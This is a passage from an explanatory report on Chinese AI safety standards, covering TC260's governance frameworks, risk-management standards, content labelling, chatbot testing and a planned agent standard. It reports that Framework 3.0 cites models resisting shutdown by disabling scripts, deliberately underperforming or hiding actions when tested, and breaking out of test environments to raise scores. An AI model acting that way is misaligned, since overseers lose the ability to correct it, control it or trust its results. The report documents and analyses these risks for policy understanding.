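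The first half of that conclusion is well supported for agents. The conversion that committee experts raised in December 2025 would follow a pilot phase, and the pilots have begun. The point about market access is more speculative, because SESEC doesn't cite any AI guidance document that has become a condition for selling a product.

The series is voluntary, but developers may face commercial pressure to comply before any legal requirement. If the large Chinese platforms deal only with agents that have an identity code, developers will need one to reach those platforms' users.

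## What does the safety and governance part cover, and when does it bind anyone?

Group G of the Guidelines has two entries, one on safety and one on governance, and neither binds anyone. Obligations come later, when the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) makes a standard mandatory, when a regulator uses a voluntary standard to judge whether a company has followed a rule, or when a customer requires a company to meet a standard. China has already created such obligations for labels on AI-generated content and for the safety of public chatbots, and it has started to do so for agents.

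### The two entries

The safety entry covers the whole life cycle of AI technology, products and services. Its eight families of standards are basic safety; data, algorithms and models; networks and systems; safety management and services; testing; safety labelling; content identifiers, which mark a text, image or recording as AI-generated; and the safety of finished products.

The governance entry calls for requirements and tests for reliability, traceability and robustness (the ability to keep working when conditions change or someone interferes with the system). It also covers ethics, including fairness, explainability, ethical risk assessment and ethics reviews.

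Neither entry mentions that people might lose control of an AI system or use one to make weapons. The headings are broad enough to cover both subjects. For example, safety testing could include a test of what a model knows about nerve agents, but the Guidelines don't call for one. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has supplied most of the missing detail.

### TC260's safety frameworks

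TC260 released its first list of AI risks and countermeasures, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), on 9 September 2024, three months after the date on the Guidelines. It already included both of the missing dangers: that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might gather resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans.

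The framework's countermeasures were uneven. To address weapons risks, developers were to keep sensitive material out of the training data and trace how customers use their systems. The framework listed loss of control as an ethical risk, but the closest it came to a measure against it was a call for emergency controls on AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. It also proposed a register of systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but did not set the level.

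Framework 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the structure of the first version, and most of the additions came from a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for developing, deploying, running and using AI. One is the ability to return to an earlier version of a model if the new one malfunctions.

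The fullest English account of what changed is *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, by Sheehan and Singer (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. They point to a longer treatment of jobs and social effects, and to the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. The remedy was a single line about strengthening assessment, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

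They also cite the exclusion of weapons data from training as one of version 2.0's countermeasures, though version 1.0 already had it in nearly the same words. Version 2.0 added that terrorists might obtain weapons knowledge through models that look up outside documents as they answer, in which case filtering the training data would not be enough. The guidance on control changed more, with version 2.0 calling for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and suggesting circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

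TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026. The drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and CAC's own data and technology centre, according to CAC's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's preface raises the possibility that self-improving AI will exceed human foresight and control.

Version 1.0 had described loss of control as a problem for the future. Version 3.0 lists related behaviour among the present faults of models, and cites industry reports of three kinds:

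- models that kept working after an order to shut down, by changing or disabling the shutdown script;
- models that noticed a test and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done;
- models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

Version 3.0 is the first to have a separate section on agents, and it also has a nine-page appendix on managing their risks. The section covers four weak points: identity and permissions, planning, the tools an agent calls, and memory. For example, an agent that pays a company's invoices might have access to more accounts than it needs, misread an instruction, receive false data from a compromised tool, or store a fraudulent account number and use it again the next month. Version 3.0 also treats robots and other embodied AI separately, and includes the risk that one faulty machine disrupts a whole fleet.

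The measures are supposed to match the level of risk, which depends on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. For new technology, the framework recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test it under supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences.

### From frameworks to standards

The frameworks list problems and measures, which TC260 still has to turn into standards. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 released a draft *AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)*, which sets out the existing and future standards needed to carry out the framework. Sheehan and Singer report that ten days after version 2.0 of the framework was released, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading AI risks.

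Much of the work in 2026 was on particular sectors. In January the committee's secretariat issued a draft practice guide with general rules for the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026). A practice guide is a technical document that supports standards but is not itself a standard. The drafters came from two large state banks, government data centres for health, education and emergency management, and companies including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant.

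On 18 July WG9, the committee's AI safety group, discussed six guidance documents on the safe use of AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. Members voted on moving them to the consultation stage, according to a Sina repost, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026). The documents fit into a national programme of 146 AI standards projects, which Yicai reported that month. The programme covers work ranging from computing infrastructure to safety in several of the same sectors.

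None of the projects in these accounts specifically addresses weapons knowledge or keeping control of very capable models, so the most serious risks in the frameworks have the least visible follow-up. The closest follow-up is a planned mandatory standard for agents.

### Two standards for managing risk

Bodies other than TC260 also write safety standards. TC28/SC42 wrote GB/T 46347-2025, which gives a method for scoring how well an organisation manages AI risk. CAICT and 22 universities, institutes and companies then wrote YD/T 7173-2026, an industry standard on the same subject, which MIIT approved in July 2026.

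| | GB/T 46347-2025 | YD/T 7173-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Recommended national standard | Industry standard |
| Institute behind it | CESI | CAICT |
| Main purpose | Assessing an organisation's risk management | Setting the abilities that AI developers and users need to control risk |
| Grading | Scores the organisation | Grades each risk as low, medium, high or severe |
| Date | Published 5 October 2025 | In force since 1 November 2026 |

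In Yicai's examples from the industry standard, a small financial loss or minor damage to an organisation's reputation is a low risk. A risk is severe if it could halt a key part of the business, leak critical data or ruin the organisation's reputation. The grade depends more on the possible damage than on the type of model. If a shop's chatbot occasionally promised refunds the shop did not owe, the risk would probably be low, but the same chatbot with access to the full customer database could pose a severe risk.

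The standard has a separate scale for risks that an organisation cannot accept, called hidden dangers, which are graded as major, moderate or general. It also provides a risk checklist, an assessment table and report templates, and matches each category of risk to the abilities needed to control it. These abilities fall under eight headings: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability. Under accountability, for instance, an organisation has to bring in independent audits of how the system runs and what it produces.

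The two standards overlap heavily. Both concern how an organisation finds, assesses and handles AI risks, and a company could use most of the same paperwork for each. MIIT approved its standard nine months after the national one came out, despite the rule against duplicating recommended national standards. The ministry presumably regards the subjects as different, with some justification, since one standard mainly rates the organisation while the other goes further into the technical controls on its systems. But a bank would have trouble seeing why it needed both. CAICT plans trials in health care and finance, and CESI has its own pilots in finance.

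### Labels: a mandatory standard and a rule

Content identifiers are the most direct link between the Guidelines and a legal duty. In June 2024, they appeared as two words in the safety entry. That September, TC260's first framework called for standards and regulations on labelling, with explicit labels that people can see or hear and implicit ones that software can read.

CAC and three other bodies issued a rule on labelling AI-generated content in March 2025, and SAC published a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025. The rule sets out who must label what, and the standard specifies how. For example, the text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, which is 50 pixels for an image measuring 1,000 by 1,500 pixels.

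The implicit label goes into the file's metadata and identifies the company that generated the content. Online platforms have to check for it when someone uploads a file. If they find it, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find no label but detect signs of AI, they mark the content as suspected AI output. A platform can only read another company's label if both use the same format.

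Labelling was a good candidate for quick standard-setting because CAC already had rules on synthetic media, the technical problem was fairly narrow, and a regulator can check a label by looking at the file. Fairness and explainability, which are in the governance entry, have none of these advantages.

### Chatbots: a voluntary standard with a filing behind it

The safety of generative AI services is handled separately, under the Interim Measures for generative AI that CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023. The Measures have applied since 15 August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, that covers the main public chatbots. The Measures do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public.

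The Measures prohibit many kinds of content but do not explain how to measure whether a model is safe enough. TC260 addressed this in February 2024 with a technical document, TC260-003, which told providers to assess their services against it and submit the results when they filed. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025.

Unlike the large-model testing standard GB/T 45288, TC260-003 sets pass marks. It lists 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. A manual check must use at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

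A chatbot could pass that test by refusing every question, so the document also sets required refusal rates. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't block every sensitive subject. Providers also may not train on a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful.

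A provider could in theory ignore such a standard and prove the safety of its service in another way. But the officials who handle the filing have the standard as a ready-made test, and a company that wants to launch on time has little reason to argue. The standard is therefore close to compulsory for a public chatbot, though it remains voluntary for a factory that runs a model internally.

### Agents and softer kinds of pressure

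By late July 2026, SAC had approved a project for a mandatory standard on agents, *Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications* (20263116-Q-252), with CAC in charge. China Mobile, CESI and the national computer emergency response centre lead the drafting. The standard will cover agents that companies offer to the public and turn broad safety limits into requirements that a laboratory can test, according to Xinhua's *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026). The same report describes the standard as a legal basis for supervision, market access and testing. The standard is meant to address leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and agents that stray from what the user intended.

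This qualifies Geopolitechs' argument, made after Framework 2.0, that CAC had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its generative AI rules and had instead kept its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. That was a fair description in 2025, but a mandatory standard is binding even if engineers on a committee draft it.

Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 3.0 is not compulsory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. He added that following it could earn a company its users' trust. The presenter noted in a fuller copy of the interview on 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework also specifies what is prohibited when downloading and using open-source models.

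Customers may add to the pressure, though the demand that SESEC expects for assessments under GB/T 46347-2025 is still only a forecast.

All of these routes depend on someone being able to test for compliance, and that testing is still weak. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. These are harder to check than a label. Another official said the aim is to combine company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators.

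### Guardrails or industrial policy?

Sheehan and Singer see standards and model evaluations as China's attempt to develop AI both quickly and safely. Standards can act as light guardrails without burdensome new regulation because technical experts can revise them quickly and companies help write them. Sheehan and Singer think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, in both its statements and its actions.

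There is good evidence for the second point. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the first priority. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy and society, and safety bodies now justify their work in the plan's terms. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents safety as the core that has to be built into a "flywheel" of development. An Economic Daily commentary, *以安全治理护航人工智能产业创新* (2026), presents Framework 3.0 as protection for innovation in the AI industry.

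The guardrails are lighter for factories and business software than for chatbots, whose providers must pass tests on 31 risks before launch. Sheehan and Singer themselves note that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules.

The standards can also be read as a form of industrial policy. SESEC's reports lend themselves to this reading because they cover in detail market access, supplier requirements and the competition between institutes to lead a subject. Some safety documents support it too. The framework counts foreign export controls on chips and software as a safety risk, which makes a secure domestic supply chain part of AI safety. Xinhua's report on the agent standard calls influence over the rules a core competitive strength and presents the project as a way for China to gain that influence internationally.

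The two readings are compatible, but they differ on which standards should become binding next. If standards are mainly guardrails, the next binding ones should cover the gravest risks in TC260's frameworks. If they are mainly industrial policy, the next should cover the products China most wants to sell. Agents fit both descriptions, so the mandatory standard is weak evidence for either reading. A binding test for weapons knowledge would be stronger evidence for the guardrail reading, because it would bring little commercial benefit.

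New legislation could make the distinction matter less to companies. On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, one of the four issuers of the Guidelines, said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of AI systems, ifeng reported. The Guidelines had already planned life-cycle standards in 2024, so the promise of faster legislation matters more. A law that required companies to follow those standards could make many of them binding at once, without SAC having to issue each one as a mandatory standard.
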